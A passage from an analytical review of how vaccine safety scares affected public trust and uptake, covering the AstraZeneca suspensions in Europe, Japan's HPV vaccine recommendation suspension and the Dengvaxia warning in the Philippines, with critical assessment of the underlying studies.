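Agosti and colleagues also estimate an upward shift in hesitancy of 0.230 when the EMA opened its investigation on 11 March, but the estimated jump on that day was only about 0.03. The larger figure is the gap between the model's rising trend before 11 March and its falling trend afterwards, with both lines projected back to the start of the survey. The gap shrinks by 0.007 a day, which brings it to about 0.03 four weeks later, on 11 March. Hesitancy had been climbing since mid-February, before any government suspended the vaccine.

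Petersen and colleagues were polling about 500 people a month in each of eight countries, and their March round, from the 10th to the 16th, happened to span the first suspensions. They asked whether people would follow the health authorities' advice to get an approved vaccine. In the five countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine (Denmark, Sweden, Germany, France and Italy), agreement was 11 points lower on the following days than on 10 March. It barely changed in Hungary, Britain and the United States. Agreement fell by a further 7 points after a country's own government suspended the vaccine, which suggests that people had first reacted to suspensions abroad.

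The timing is precise, but the baseline is small. If the 500 interviews in each country were spread evenly over the week, there were about 70 per country per day, so the one day before the suspensions covers roughly 360 people across all five countries. The United States is also an odd choice for the comparison group because it never authorised this vaccine. And the fall may not have meant that people would refuse a vaccine. Another Danish survey, which asked for a yes or no on each of the same days, found no decrease. Petersen and colleagues think people may have become less sure of their answer without changing it.

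*Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) used an event study to estimate changes in hesitancy for each week before and after the suspensions. Hesitancy across the EU was 4 points higher in the week after the suspensions, but most of the increase then faded. The increase occurred among people with low trust in science, whose hesitancy rose by more than 8 points relative to people with high trust, while the high-trust group hardly reacted. Trust in the CDC divided Americans in a similar way. The sample size and questions suggest that the data come from the same Eurofound survey as the 28-country result, so this study probably doesn't independently confirm that result.

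Albanese and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the EMA's statement rather than that of the suspensions. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off and assumes they are otherwise alike. The cut-off was the EMA's press conference at 17:00 on 18 March, and the respondents lived in Luxembourg and neighbouring parts of Belgium, France and Germany. In their simplest model, willingness to get vaccinated rose from 34% just before the press conference to 83% just after it.

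The estimate is hard to believe. Over the whole survey, from early March to mid-April, 83% of respondents were willing, so confidence would have had to fall by more than half and then recover completely within days. No other survey recorded such a swing. The estimate effectively used 132 people, and its confidence interval runs from 14 to 93 points. In the same data, the share of women jumped from 45% to 68% at the cut-off, and the share of graduates from 34% to 51%. These jumps could easily be chance with so few respondents, but the sample is also too small to rule out that a change in who was answering produced much of the result. The statement probably did reassure some people, but the study can't show how many, or separate the statement's effect from that of the governments' decisions to resume vaccinations.

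The simplest design compares surveys from before and after an event and attributes the change to whatever happened in between. *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions* (de Vries, Claassen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 2,628 Dutch people in two rounds, one shortly before the Dutch suspension and one just after vaccinations resumed. Intentions to get vaccinated did not change significantly. Willingness to take the AstraZeneca vaccine was 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale than willingness to take Covid-19 vaccines in general. That gap doesn't show how much the suspension reduced willingness to take AstraZeneca, because it was already less popular than other Covid-19 vaccines before the suspension.

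The University of Stirling's *AstraZeneca suspension did not impact vaccine intentions* reports that the suspensions had no effect on people's plans to get vaccinated in Britain. This agrees with Petersen and colleagues' findings in countries that did not suspend the vaccine.

### Actual injections

Jain and Lorgelly used difference-in-differences to compare vaccination records from 19 countries that paused the vaccine and 9 that did not, from the third to the eighteenth week of 2021. First-dose coverage was 0.52 points lower in the countries that paused, and coverage with both doses was 1.49 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their use of AstraZeneca's vaccine specifically.

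This is good news for regulators, but it doesn't prove that the suspensions were harmless. Based on its p-value of 0.86, the first-dose result is compatible with anything from a loss of about six points to a gain of about five. Vaccines were also scarce that spring, so if one person turned down an appointment, someone more willing could take it. Many younger adults did not yet have an appointment to turn down. Jain and Lorgelly left out Denmark and Norway because these countries did not resume using the vaccine, so the result applies only to pauses that ended.

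A study within Italy by Deiana and colleagues, described in VoxEU's *Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy*, found a much larger effect. It compared AstraZeneca injections with Pfizer injections, which continued throughout. The Italian authorities stopped one batch of AstraZeneca on 11 March and the rest on 15 March. Injections of the two vaccines had followed parallel trends until the authorities stopped the first batch. After the suspension ended on 19 March, AstraZeneca injections were 55% below the level that the earlier pattern implied, and two weeks later they were 58% below. The shortfall was larger in regions where more people searched Google for "thrombosis" and smaller in regions that had seen more Covid-19.

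Using Pfizer as the comparison has a drawback, because some Italians may have switched to it. Each switch lowers the AstraZeneca count by one and raises the Pfizer count by one, so the gap widens by two injections even though the person still gets vaccinated. Carrieri and colleagues summarise the Italian result as substitution towards Pfizer. The 55% therefore reflects trust in AstraZeneca's vaccine alone, and the number of Italians who put off vaccination altogether must have been smaller.

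### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it measured | Period after the suspensions | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and colleagues | Willingness to follow official advice to get vaccinated | Days | 11 points lower in suspending countries |
| Agosti and colleagues | Hesitancy about any vaccine | Up to 12 days | 6.8 points higher than in other countries |
| Carrieri and colleagues | Hesitancy about any vaccine | Week by week | 4 points higher for about a week |
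| de Vries and colleagues | Intention to get any vaccine | Just after resumption | No significant change |
| Jain and Lorgelly | Injections of any vaccine | About seven weeks | No significant change |
| Deiana and colleagues (in VoxEU) | Injections of AstraZeneca compared with Pfizer | About two weeks after resumption | 55 to 58% lower |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different outcomes at different times. Trust in AstraZeneca fell a lot and stayed down for at least a few weeks. Willingness to get any Covid vaccine dipped by several points around the middle of March and then mostly recovered, so a survey taken within days would show a drop that one taken in May would miss. Petersen and colleagues add that willingness had been rising in most of their countries since December, so a survey that compares late March with early February can find no change even if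 the suspensions undid a month of gains.

The lack of a gap in AstraZeneca injections between countries that suspended the vaccine and those that did not is harder to reconcile with the Italian result. One possible explanation is that people also avoided the vaccine in countries that never suspended it. Jain and Lorgelly found that its use grew slowly everywhere compared with that of all vaccines together, and their method cannot detect a loss shared by both groups of countries.

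### Trust in the authorities

Hardly any surveys asked about trust in the oversight regime. The Dutch survey found that trust in the government's vaccination campaign fell by 0.2 points on a five-point scale. This is a better measurement than the American one, which relied on people recalling how their own trust had changed. But a vaccination campaign delivers vaccines, so the Dutch question measured trust in the operator at least as much as trust in the bodies that check for side effects.

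The Eurofound survey asked about trust in national governments, the EU, health systems and drug companies. Agosti and colleagues report that trust in all four declined until a few days before the main suspensions, then levelled off or rose slightly. They also write that trust in governments and drug companies declined more strongly after the suspensions, which is difficult to reconcile with the first description. Neither description covers medicines regulators. Albanese and colleagues use the word "trust" in their title but measured willingness to get vaccinated. They used trust in government and science to help explain who was willing and to check whether their sample had changed at the cut-off, where they found no clear jump in either kind of trust.

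### How much of the fall was warranted

The side effect was real, so some loss of trust in the vaccine was warranted. People under 50 developed brain clots at about nine times the expected rate, and the EMA confirmed the danger within a month. People who called the vaccine unsafe in March because it might occasionally cause a fatal clot were right, and they reached that view before the regulator did.

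People who thought the vaccine was more likely to harm than protect them were probably wrong. Gonzalez Dorta, Verbeeck and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Utilising the Benefit Risk Assessment of Vaccines (BRAVE) toolkit* that every 100,000 doses prevented 1,140 hospital admissions and 261 deaths in Europe up to the end of 2021, compared with roughly one case of the clotting disorder. They found that the benefits exceeded the risk in every age group. The EMA funded the study and several EMA staff worked on it, but the margin is so wide that moderate errors would not reverse the average result.

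Their comparison assumes that the use of other vaccines would have stayed the same, so it effectively compares AstraZeneca with no vaccine. A young German who could get Pfizer the following week had good reason to prefer it, and the government soon recommended the same for people that age. A 70-year-old who could only get AstraZeneca had much more to lose by waiting. YouGov's question about whether the vaccine was "safe" doesn't separate these two cases, so the 11-point fall in Germany reflects both good judgement and overreaction, in unknown proportions.

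The regime's work in March also gave people mixed evidence for judging it. The EMA found the signal quickly and published the expected and observed numbers of cases, along with the denominator, so readers did not have to guess what "a small number" meant. But its early reassurance about clots in general missed the problem, and people who heard only "safe and effective" on 18 March had some reason to feel misled in April, even though the written statement had described the possible link.

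### Pausing, poor coordination or changing advice

Cooke had warned during the investigation that the pauses might harm trust in vaccines, Research Professional News reported. The evidence partly supports her. Hesitancy rose more where governments suspended the vaccine, and in Italy demand did not change in response to news reports of clots before the authorities stepped in. Agosti and colleagues found no difference in hesitancy trends before 16 March between countries that suspended the vaccine and those that did not. This counts against the explanation that the suspensions were partly a response to public alarm that was already growing.

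The lack of coordination probably mattered too, since some people lost confidence before their own government acted. Petersen and colleagues recommend that national authorities share information quickly, so that each can explain a neighbour's decision to its own public. That seems sensible, but there has been no coordinated suspension to compare with this one. A single EU-wide pause would have kept governments from publicly contradicting each other, but it would also have stopped AstraZeneca vaccinations in the ten member states that carried on.

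The effect of the repeated changes of advice has the least evidence. The Eurofound data end on 28 March, before most of the new age limits. Jain and Lorgelly repeated their analysis without the 12 countries that later imposed such limits, and the result did not change. The Italian shortfall had reached 58% before the EMA's announcement of 7 April, so the later restrictions did not start it, though they may have helped make it permanent.

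Denmark changed course least, because it suspended the vaccine on the first day and never brought it back. In one Danish survey, overall willingness to get vaccinated did not fall between February and late March. Petersen and colleagues object that willingness had been rising until the suspension, so it may then have dropped without this survey being able to detect it. Even so, permanently dropping one vaccine did not visibly turn Danes against the others.

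## Japan's suspended recommendation of the HPV vaccine, 2013 to 2022

Most European governments ended their AstraZeneca suspensions within days, but Japan's health ministry took almost nine years to settle a similar question about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Uptake among girls fell from about 70% to below 1%. The lack of a final decision may not explain the whole drop, because newspapers had turned against the vaccine at the same time and families had stopped getting reminders.

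### A free vaccine without a recommendation

Japan began subsidising the vaccine for teenage girls in late 2010 and added it to the routine programme in April 2013, when a safety scare had already begun. *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026) traces the scare to a March 2013 story in the *Asahi Shimbun*, a leading newspaper, about a girl who had trouble walking and doing maths after her vaccination. Parents, doctors, lawyers and politicians formed a victims' group that month, and videos of girls with uncontrollable movements spread through the national media.

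In May the ministry's committee on adverse reactions examined the cases and found no safety signal. But on 14 June, according to the ministry's report on HPV vaccination, *HPVワクチンの接種状況について（報告）* (2025), the committee advised against actively recommending the vaccine until officials could give the public proper information and knew more about how often girls developed lasting pain for which a link with the vaccine "could not be denied". The committee set no deadline and did not say how much evidence would be enough.

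The ministry told local authorities to stop promoting the vaccine but never banned it or stopped paying for it. A girl could still get it free from a clinic, though usually only if her family already knew about it and asked.

### Findings without a decision

In January 2014 the ministry concluded that the symptoms were psychosomatic and not caused by the vaccine, but said it needed more studies before promoting the vaccine again (Suzuki and Hosono, 2018, *No association between HPV vaccine and reported post-vaccination symptoms*). Newspapers ran headlines such as "Committee Says It's All in Their Head", and the victims' group rejected the finding. According to Ellingson and colleagues, for years the committee repeatedly dismissed a link, the press and campaigners objected, and the ministry left the suspension in place.

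The ministry did not lift the suspension, even though a finding supported the vaccine's safety. A parent who judged the ministry by its actions could reasonably suspect that it knew of a danger it wasn't admitting. In December 2015 the World Health Organization's vaccine safety advisers criticised Japan for leaving young women vulnerable to preventable cancers, but the ministry kept the suspension for another six years.

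It decided to end the suspension in November 2021 and resumed the recommendation in April 2022. It also offered free catch-up vaccination for three years to women born between fiscal years 1997 and 2007. (Japan's fiscal year runs from April to March, and all the birth years below are fiscal years.)

### The Nagoya study

The best-known Japanese evidence on the symptoms came from a survey by the city of Nagoya. In January 2015 a local group of people who believed the vaccine had harmed them asked the mayor for an investigation, and the group then helped researchers at the city's university choose 24 symptoms to ask about. That September the city mailed an anonymous questionnaire to 71,177 young women and received 29,846 usable responses, 20,748 of them from vaccinated women.

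Suzuki and Hosono calculated an age-adjusted odds ratio for each of 24 symptoms, which is the odds of having the symptom among vaccinated women divided by the odds among unvaccinated women. A harmful vaccine should produce ratios above 1. None of the ratios was significantly above 1, and 14 were significantly below it, including the ratio for cold feet (0.79). The vaccine is unlikely to prevent cold feet. More probably, girls in poor health were less likely to get vaccinated, a bias that could also hide a small harm.

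Some secondary results went the other way. Vaccinated women were more likely to have seen a hospital doctor about heavy or irregular periods and severe headaches. When the researchers excluded symptoms that had begun before the vaccination years, the odds of a hospital visit were significantly higher for vaccinated women for 13 of the 24 symptoms. The most alarming odds ratio, 6.15 for forgetting basic written characters, depended on very few visits by unvaccinated women. Suzuki and Hosono suggest that vaccinated women may have gone to the doctor because they were worried about the vaccine, or misremembered their symptoms as starting after the injection. The women received the questionnaire after more than two years of frightening news about the vaccine, which probably distorted their answers and made the survey less able to settle the dispute.

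The study also provides little evidence about rare, severe illness. In *A Nationwide Epidemiological Survey of Adolescent Patients With Diverse Symptoms*, Fukushima, Hara and colleagues (2022) asked hospital departments about teenagers whose long-lasting pain or problems with movement or memory kept them from school or work. They estimated that 20.2 per 100,000 unvaccinated girls had such symptoms over six months. At that rate, about four of Nagoya's vaccinated respondents would have had them, so the questionnaire could easily have missed a doubling of the rate.

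Other researchers reached a different conclusion from the data Nagoya published. *A Reassessment of Serious Adverse Events After Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* cites a 2019 paper by Yaju and Tsubaki, who took account of the time between vaccination and symptoms and reported a possible association. In *A Long-Term Observation on the Possible Adverse Effects in Japanese Adolescent Girls*, Hineno and Ikeda (2021) used their own diagnostic criteria to attribute the symptoms of 87 of their 200 patients to the vaccine. They accept that nobody has demonstrated a causal link, and their study could not do so because it had no comparison group. Studies in other countries found no increased risk of the conditions that campaigners blamed on the vaccine, so the balance of evidence clearly supports the ministry's 2014 position.

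### Coverage by year of birth

In *Human Papillomavirus Vaccination by Birth Fiscal Year in Japan*, Yagi, Ueda and colleagues (2024) calculated the share of girls born in each year who had received at least one dose. The average was 72% for those born from 1994 to 1999, who were mostly eligible before the suspension. The lowest share was 0.84%, for those born in 2002.

| Year of birth | Situation while eligible | First dose by the end of routine eligibility, at about 16 | First dose by March 2026, including catch-up |
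|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Mostly before the suspension | 79.5% | 87.7% |
| 2000 | Suspension began at about 13 | 14.0% | 49.7% |
| 2002 | Suspension throughout | 0.8% | 45.7% |
| 2004 | Suspension, with mailed information in the last year | 10.2% | 51.4% |
| 2006 | Mailed information from about 14, recommendation in the last year | 25.2% | 51.7% |
| 2009 | Recommendation from about 13 | 55.1% | 55.1% |

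The newest figures show that the catch-up programme reached far more women than the early results suggested. Among women born in 2001 to 2003, 8 to 10% had a first dose in each of the programme's first two years, and about 26% did in the third, which was the last chance to start free of charge. The recommendation was the same in all three years, so the deadline probably accounts for much of the rise. The figures come from Yagi (2026), *HPVワクチンの2025年度末までの累積接種率*, a paper for the ministry's committee, and from Sapporo's *HPVワクチン年齢別累積初回接種率*, a city table that includes national totals.

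### Estimated cancers and deaths

Simms, Hanley and colleagues (2020) estimated the health effects of the drop in vaccination in *Impact of HPV vaccine hesitancy on cervical cancer in Japan*. According to Hokkaido University's *HPV vaccine hesitancy in Japan could result in 5,000 additional death* (2020), their model used Japanese data on HPV infection, cancer screening, and cervical cancer cases and deaths. It compared the actual collapse in coverage with a scenario in which coverage stayed at about 70% from 2013. The main result, according to the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), was that the loss of coverage from 2013 to 2019 would cause 24,600 to 27,300 extra cancers and 5,000 to 5,700 extra deaths among women born from 1994 to 2007.

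These predictions cover the women's whole lives, and most of the deaths would come decades from now. They also assume no catch-up vaccination. If Japan had restored 70% coverage among 12-year-olds in 2020 and vaccinated half of those aged 13 to 20, it could have prevented 3,000 to 3,400 of the deaths. The real catch-up programme achieved roughly that coverage, but it started two years later, when many of the women were in their twenties and more of them would already have caught the virus, so it will have prevented fewer deaths than the model's best case.

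The model compares Japan with a country that had no scare, so it doesn't show how many of these deaths the ministry caused. Some parents would have refused the vaccine after the newspaper stories whatever the ministry did.

### How far press coverage explains the fall

Denmark and Ireland had similar scares but did not suspend their recommendations. In Denmark, critical newspaper stories from 2013 and a television documentary in March 2015 brought vaccination coverage down from about 95% to 47% in 2016. Irish uptake fell from 87% in the 2014–15 school year to 51% two years later, according to *A qualitative study of parental views of HPV vaccination in Ireland*. This suggests that hostile reporting could roughly halve uptake by itself, whereas uptake in Japan fell by about 99% and stayed there for years.

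These countries also show that a clear public finding is not enough to stop uptake from falling. In November 2015 the European Medicines Agency's safety committee concluded that the evidence did not support a link between HPV vaccines and two of the feared syndromes. An Irish broadcaster showed its own documentary the following month, and uptake kept falling.

Uptake recovered in Denmark and Ireland after both countries launched campaigns in 2017. The Danish health authorities worked with the country's cancer society and medical association, and used Facebook to tell the stories of women who had had cervical cancer. Ireland brought together about three dozen organisations and sent parents leaflets months before their daughters became eligible. Laura Brennan, a young woman who was dying of cervical cancer, was a prominent advocate for the vaccine there. Ellingson and colleagues report coverage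 of 89% in Denmark and 73% in Ireland by 2024. *Vaccination against HPV* reports that the share of Danish parents in doubt fell from 38% before the campaign to 14% in 2019. These figures don't isolate the effect of the campaigns, because press coverage also became less hostile.

### How far the loss of reminders explains it

A few Japanese local governments resumed writing to families during the suspension, which allows a partial test. In July 2019 Isumi, a small city, sent a leaflet to all 139 girls there in their last year of eligibility. It described cervical cancer and the vaccine's known side effects, and stated that the national recommendation was still suspended. *The last strategy for re-dissemination of HPV vaccination in Japan* (Ueda, Yagi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the number of vaccinated girls rose from 2 (1.4%) to 14 (10.1%) by December. None of the girls born a year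 earlier, who got no leaflet, had the vaccine. The numbers are small, but the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Only 97 of Japan's 1,741 local governments were sending such leaflets.

In October 2020 the ministry told all local governments to send families information about the vaccine, which it still did not recommend. Yagi and colleagues published vaccination rates for each school grade that cover the period that followed. Adding the rates for the five eligible grades in a given year gives the coverage that girls would reach by age 16 if those rates continued.

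| Fiscal year | Implied coverage by 16 | What the ministry was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.2% | No recommendation and no national mailing |
| 2020 | 15.8% | Mailings began in the second half |
| 2021 | 38.2% | Mailings continued; in November it decided to resume the recommendation |
| 2022 | 43.2% | Recommendation resumed |

Most of the rise came before the recommendation returned. The 2021 figure is somewhat inflated, since hardly any of that year's 16-year-olds had been vaccinated earlier, and the last few months of that year came after the November decision. Teenagers were also getting Covid-19 vaccines that year, which may have made vaccination seem more normal. But *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void Left by Suspension* (Yagi, Ueda and colleagues, 2022) also credits the mailings for the first jump, from 1.3% to 9.0% among 16-year-olds in 2020, before anyone had announced an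 end to the suspension.

*Japanese Mothers' Intention to HPV Vaccinate Their Daughters* reports a contrary result. In an online survey from December 2019, a leaflet without a recommendation did not make mothers more willing to vaccinate their daughters. But reading a leaflet for a survey is different from getting a letter about your own daughter. After seven years, the official letters may have not only reminded parents about the vaccine but also suggested to them that the government no longer thought it dangerous.

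### What the missing decision did

The three explanations are hard to separate because each contributed to the next. Press coverage helped cause and then prolong the suspension, and the suspension stopped the reminders. Most plausibly, the scare alone would have cut Japan's vaccination rate by perhaps half for a few years, as in Denmark and Ireland, and the loss of official promotion turned this into a near-total collapse. The lack of a decision mainly determined how long the collapse lasted. Even without a decision, the ministry could have shortened the collapse, since the 2020 mailings worked under the same suspension and nothing obvious prevented it from sending them in 2014.

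The decision to restore the recommendation still mattered because the catch-up programme came with it, but it did not end the argument. In December 2025, 薬害オンブズパースン会議, a campaign group on drug injuries, told the health minister in *ＨＰＶワクチンの男性への定期接種化に反対する意見書* that new victims had surged since the recommendation returned, and opposed extending routine vaccination to boys.

### What uptake says about trust in the ministry

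Yagi and colleagues (2024) refer to a dramatic decline in the public's trust in the vaccine, but they counted injections. The surveys of mothers measured willingness to vaccinate. None of these studies measured trust in the ministry, so there is no direct evidence for the usual claim that the suspension destroyed confidence in Japanese vaccine oversight.

The fall in uptake could even reflect trust in the ministry, since parents who follow official advice will vaccinate when officials recommend it and stop when they don't. The fall did not obviously spread to other vaccines, which fits this reading. In 2017 and 2018, about 95% of Japanese infants were still getting their first doses of ministry-recommended vaccines against two bacterial infections, and two thirds of 12- to 19-year-olds later had a Covid-19 vaccine.

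Much of the reluctance was also weak. In an online survey before the catch-up programme, 17 to 24% of women born in 2001 to 2003 definitely wanted the vaccine and another quarter leaned towards it. In the end 41 to 45% had it, about as many as both groups combined. However, the vaccination rate among girls born in 2009, who have had the recommendation for almost their whole period of eligibility, is still 17 percentage points below the average for those born before 2000. That gap could be due to lasting fear of the vaccine, or to justified distrust of a ministry that took eight years to act on its own finding.

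## The dengue vaccine warning in the Philippines, 2017

In November 2017 the French drug company Sanofi announced that its dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, could make later infections more severe in people who had not had dengue before vaccination. By then more than 830,000 Filipino schoolchildren had received at least one dose. A survey the next year found that confidence in vaccines of every kind had collapsed. By contrast, Europeans who came to doubt AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine did not lose faith in Pfizer's or Moderna's. Sanofi's warning was accurate, but it is hard to say how much of the collapse it caused, because it followed a hurried vaccination campaign and politicians and lawyers fought over it for years afterwards.

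### Who the vaccine helps and who it harms

Four related viruses, all spread by mosquitoes, cause dengue. A first infection is usually mild, but a second infection with a different one of these viruses is far more likely to kill. One explanation is that antibodies from the first infection attach to the new virus without disabling it and carry it into immune cells, where it multiplies. Sanofi's vaccine, Dengvaxia, may act like a first infection. It protects children who have already had dengue but can make the first real infection more dangerous for those who have not. Sanofi acknowledges the added risk but says the mechanism is unproven, according to Scientific American's *How the World’s First Dengue Vaccination Drive Ended in Disaster*.

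In Sanofi's trials, vaccination reduced severe dengue by 84% over five years among 9- to 16-year-olds who had already had the disease. Among those who had not, vaccinated children had about 2.4 times the rate of severe dengue of unvaccinated children, but the estimate is very uncertain because there were so few cases (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 12.56). The evidence of harm is firmer when younger children are included (2.87 times the rate, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 7.61).

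In *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019) applied these results to the Philippines. They assumed that 85% of the vaccinated children had already had dengue, which left about 125,000 at added risk. Even so, they estimated that the programme would cut severe dengue among vaccinated children by about 70% over five years, preventing roughly ten severe cases for each one it caused.

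That estimate may be too favourable. It assumes that one dose works as well as three, although about half the children got only one, and some of the paper's authors worked for the World Health Organization (WHO), which had recommended the vaccine. Ylade, Crisostomo and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of single-dose, live, attenuated dengue vaccine in children*, followed 2,996 children in Cebu province for about five years. A single dose reduced hospital admissions only among those who had already had dengue at least twice. Nobody in the study developed severe dengue, but it included just 182 vaccinated children who had never had the disease, too few to rule out a rare harm.

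### A campaign ahead of the evidence

In December 2015 President Benigno Aquino III and others negotiated the purchase of three million doses of the dengue vaccine, enough for a million children. The vaccine alone cost 3 billion pesos, more than the entire national vaccination programme cost that year.

Antonio and Leonila Dans, two clinical epidemiologists in Manila, read Sanofi's interim trial report and found that vaccinated Asian children aged two to five had been seven times as likely as unvaccinated ones to be hospitalized with serious dengue in the third year. Older children did better on average, but the data could not rule out harm to some of them. In March 2016 the two doctors and several colleagues wrote to the health secretary, Janette Garin. The American dengue researcher Scott Halstead published a similar warning the same month. Sanofi could not easily resolve the question because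 it had taken blood before vaccination from only 10 to 20% of trial participants and did not know which of the others had already had dengue.

Also in March, WHO's vaccine advisers called the danger a "theoretical possibility", asked for more research and supported using the vaccine where dengue was very common. The Philippines started vaccinating in April. A former head of the Philippine College of Physicians told Scientific American that a new product normally took three to five years to enter the national programme, and the authorities did not make Sanofi submit the usual local safety trials. When the Danses took their concerns to the press and Facebook, Garin warned that doctors who spread "misinformation" would be responsible for every dengue death the vaccine could have prevented. In a letter the Inquirer printed as *Safe dengue vaccine*, Sanofi assured the public that its product was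 "safe and effective".

The company later developed a blood test that could largely distinguish the effects of the vaccine from those of infection, and used it to reanalyse the trials. It announced the results in November 2017, and the government halted the programme within weeks. In Cebu, 149,023 children had received their first dose only that summer.

Sanofi disclosed the problem itself, although critics had been making the same point in public for 20 months. The Philippine health department had defended the vaccine and did not find the problem, so its case was closer to exposure by others. As in the Bayes' rule example, this gave Filipino parents grounds to trust the department less.

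### Autopsies on Facebook

Both houses of Congress held inquiries, and by February 2019 both had recommended charging former president Aquino and Garin under an anti-graft law. The families of nearly three dozen dead children also brought criminal cases against Garin and other officials for reckless imprudence amounting to homicide and for torture.

The chief public attorney, Persida Acosta, blamed the vaccine for children's deaths in videos that her office broadcast live on Facebook. Fortune reports that people watched them millions of times. In some, Acosta comforts a dead child's relatives and examines the body. Her office investigated 148 deaths with its own forensic team instead of the government's regular medical examiners.

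Experts at the Philippine General Hospital reviewed 14 deaths and published preliminary findings in February 2018. Inquirer's *Dengvaxia, fear, and (mis)trust* (2018) reports that three of the children had died of severe dengue, that the vaccine had possibly failed to protect two of them, and that the panel wanted further studies. A timeline on the immunisation site TechNet-21 summarises the findings more definitely, as "no direct link" with the vaccine.

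By September 2018 the health department had counted 154 deaths among vaccinated children, 19 of them from dengue. Some deaths were bound to occur among 830,000 children over two years, and most of the 154 had nothing to do with the vaccine. Flasche and colleagues speculate that the vaccine might account for 28% of dengue deaths among vaccinated children over five years, which would be about 5 of the 19. That is probably an overestimate, because in the trials the added risk appeared only about two years after the first dose.

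Critics of the vaccine could also overstate the danger. Halstead calculated that more than 4,000 Filipino children could need hospital treatment for dengue that the vaccine had made worse. The calculation used a trial rate of 5 per 1,000 vaccinated children who had never had dengue, which gives about 625 cases among the 125,000 Filipino children thought to be in that group. The total reaches 4,000 only if the rate is applied to nearly all the vaccinated children, including those the vaccine protected.

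Parents had no good way to find out which group their child was in. The clots linked to AstraZeneca's vaccine appeared within weeks, so most recipients soon knew they were safe, but the dengue vaccine's risk began late and could last for years. *Acceptability of the dengue vaccination among parents in urban poor communities* describes focus groups held after the suspension, in which parents felt guilty for having insisted on the vaccine and wondered whether every symptom was a side effect. Testing would have been of limited help because, as Flasche and colleagues point out, it was imperfect, would not change treatment, and might falsely reassure parents whose children could still get severe dengue.

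### The fall in confidence

The best-known figures come from *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2018). Their group, the Vaccine Confidence Project in London, surveyed 1,500 Filipinos in 2018 using representative sampling, and compared the answers with those from a 2015 survey. Participants rated how far they agreed with statements about vaccines in general.

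| Statement | Strongly agreed, 2015 | Strongly agreed, 2018 | Agreed at all, 2015 | Agreed at all, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are important for children to have | 93% | 32% | 99.5% | 76.2% |
| Vaccines are safe | 82% | 21% | 97.3% | 65.2% |
| Vaccines are effective | 82% | 22% | 97.0% | 67.9% |

News reports usually give only the first two columns. The last two show a smaller but still very large fall. Strong agreement that vaccines are important fell by 61 points but total agreement by only 23, so most of the change was from strong to weaker agreement. Total agreement that vaccines are safe, which Dengvaxia gave people more reason to worry about, fell by 32 points.

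Responses to a fourth survey statement suggest that the scare may not explain the whole decline. Larson and colleagues found that agreement that vaccines are compatible with one's religious beliefs fell from 83.8% to 67.9%, although the concerns about Dengvaxia had nothing to do with religion. Perhaps people who had turned against vaccines rated them lower on every question. But the fall could also reflect some other change in the country, or in how people answered the survey, over the three years between the two rounds. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* reports that confidence also fell sharply over the same period in Indonesia, which had no Dengvaxia programme.

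The scare is still the most likely main cause of such a large drop, and it clearly spread beyond one vaccine. In January 2018, the day after the public attorney's office examined the bodies of five vaccinated children, some parents in Zamboanga refused to let the health department give their children deworming medicine. The department distributed both the deworming pills and Dengvaxia, which otherwise have little in common, so these parents had probably lost trust in the department. No survey measured that loss well. *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed*, a study of caregivers in Cavite province, reports that parents' trust in the government declined, but trust in a government is a poor measure of trust in its drug safety system.

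### Measles

Measles cases rose in 2018, and in February 2019 the government declared an outbreak. By mid-April there were about 31,000 cases and 415 deaths. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, a study of Philippine television coverage, says that vaccination rates fell sharply after the scare and that this contributed to outbreaks of measles and polio.

The scare probably contributed, but nobody has shown how much. Vaccination coverage was 74% at the time of the outbreak, down from 88% some 10 to 15 years earlier, but those figures don't show how much of the fall came after November 2017. The health system had other problems too. *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery*, which reports policymakers' accounts of the scare, also describes a country of more than 7,000 islands with too few health workers to cover its crowded or remote areas.

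The location of the measles outbreaks is weak evidence that the dengue vaccine scare contributed to them. The dengue programme ran in Metro Manila, Central Luzon, Calabarzon and Cebu, and officials declared measles outbreaks in every region that included these places. But they also declared outbreaks in two regions outside the programme, and crowding may explain part of the pattern because measles spreads fastest where people live close together. A difference-in-differences study of measles vaccination would be a better test, though it would still miss the effect of national news that frightened parents everywhere.

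### Whether confidence has come back

Stated confidence in vaccines has mostly recovered. In 2024, 92% of Filipinos agreed that vaccines are safe, 95% that they are effective and 96% that they are important for children, according to the Vaccine Confidence Project's *The Philippines*. These figures count everyone who agreed at all, so they don't show whether strong agreement, which fell furthest, has recovered.

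The recovery was also uneven. In 2022, the share of people who called vaccines safe was 83%, well above its 2018 level, but the share who called them important was 71%, below its 2018 level. The pandemic explains the lower figure better than Dengvaxia does, because the Vaccine Confidence Project notes that belief in the importance of childhood vaccines fell in 52 of 55 countries during those years. A speaker quoted in *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit* blamed Dengvaxia for lower uptake of Covid-19 vaccines in the Philippines. That is plausible, but the US military was also running a covert online campaign at the time to turn Filipinos against a Chinese Covid-19 vaccine.

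Vaccination coverage is lower than the polls suggest. In a 2025 national survey, four in ten children aged 12 to 23 months were not fully vaccinated, Sampang (2026) reports in *DOH steps up drive to address low vaccination coverage, hesitancy*. The health department blamed procurement delays and persistent hesitancy. In *Factors affecting vaccine hesitancy among families with children*, Migriño, Gayados and colleagues (2020) surveyed 110 people in Manila and found that 95.5% believed vaccines protect, yet 36.4% were hesitant. Mass campaigns have continued despite distrust. A child vaccination drive in 2026 reached more than seven million Filipinos amid a wave of false claims online, according to Arab News' *Viral anti-vaccine posts weaponize Philippine inoculation fears* (2026).

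### The warning, the campaign and the politics

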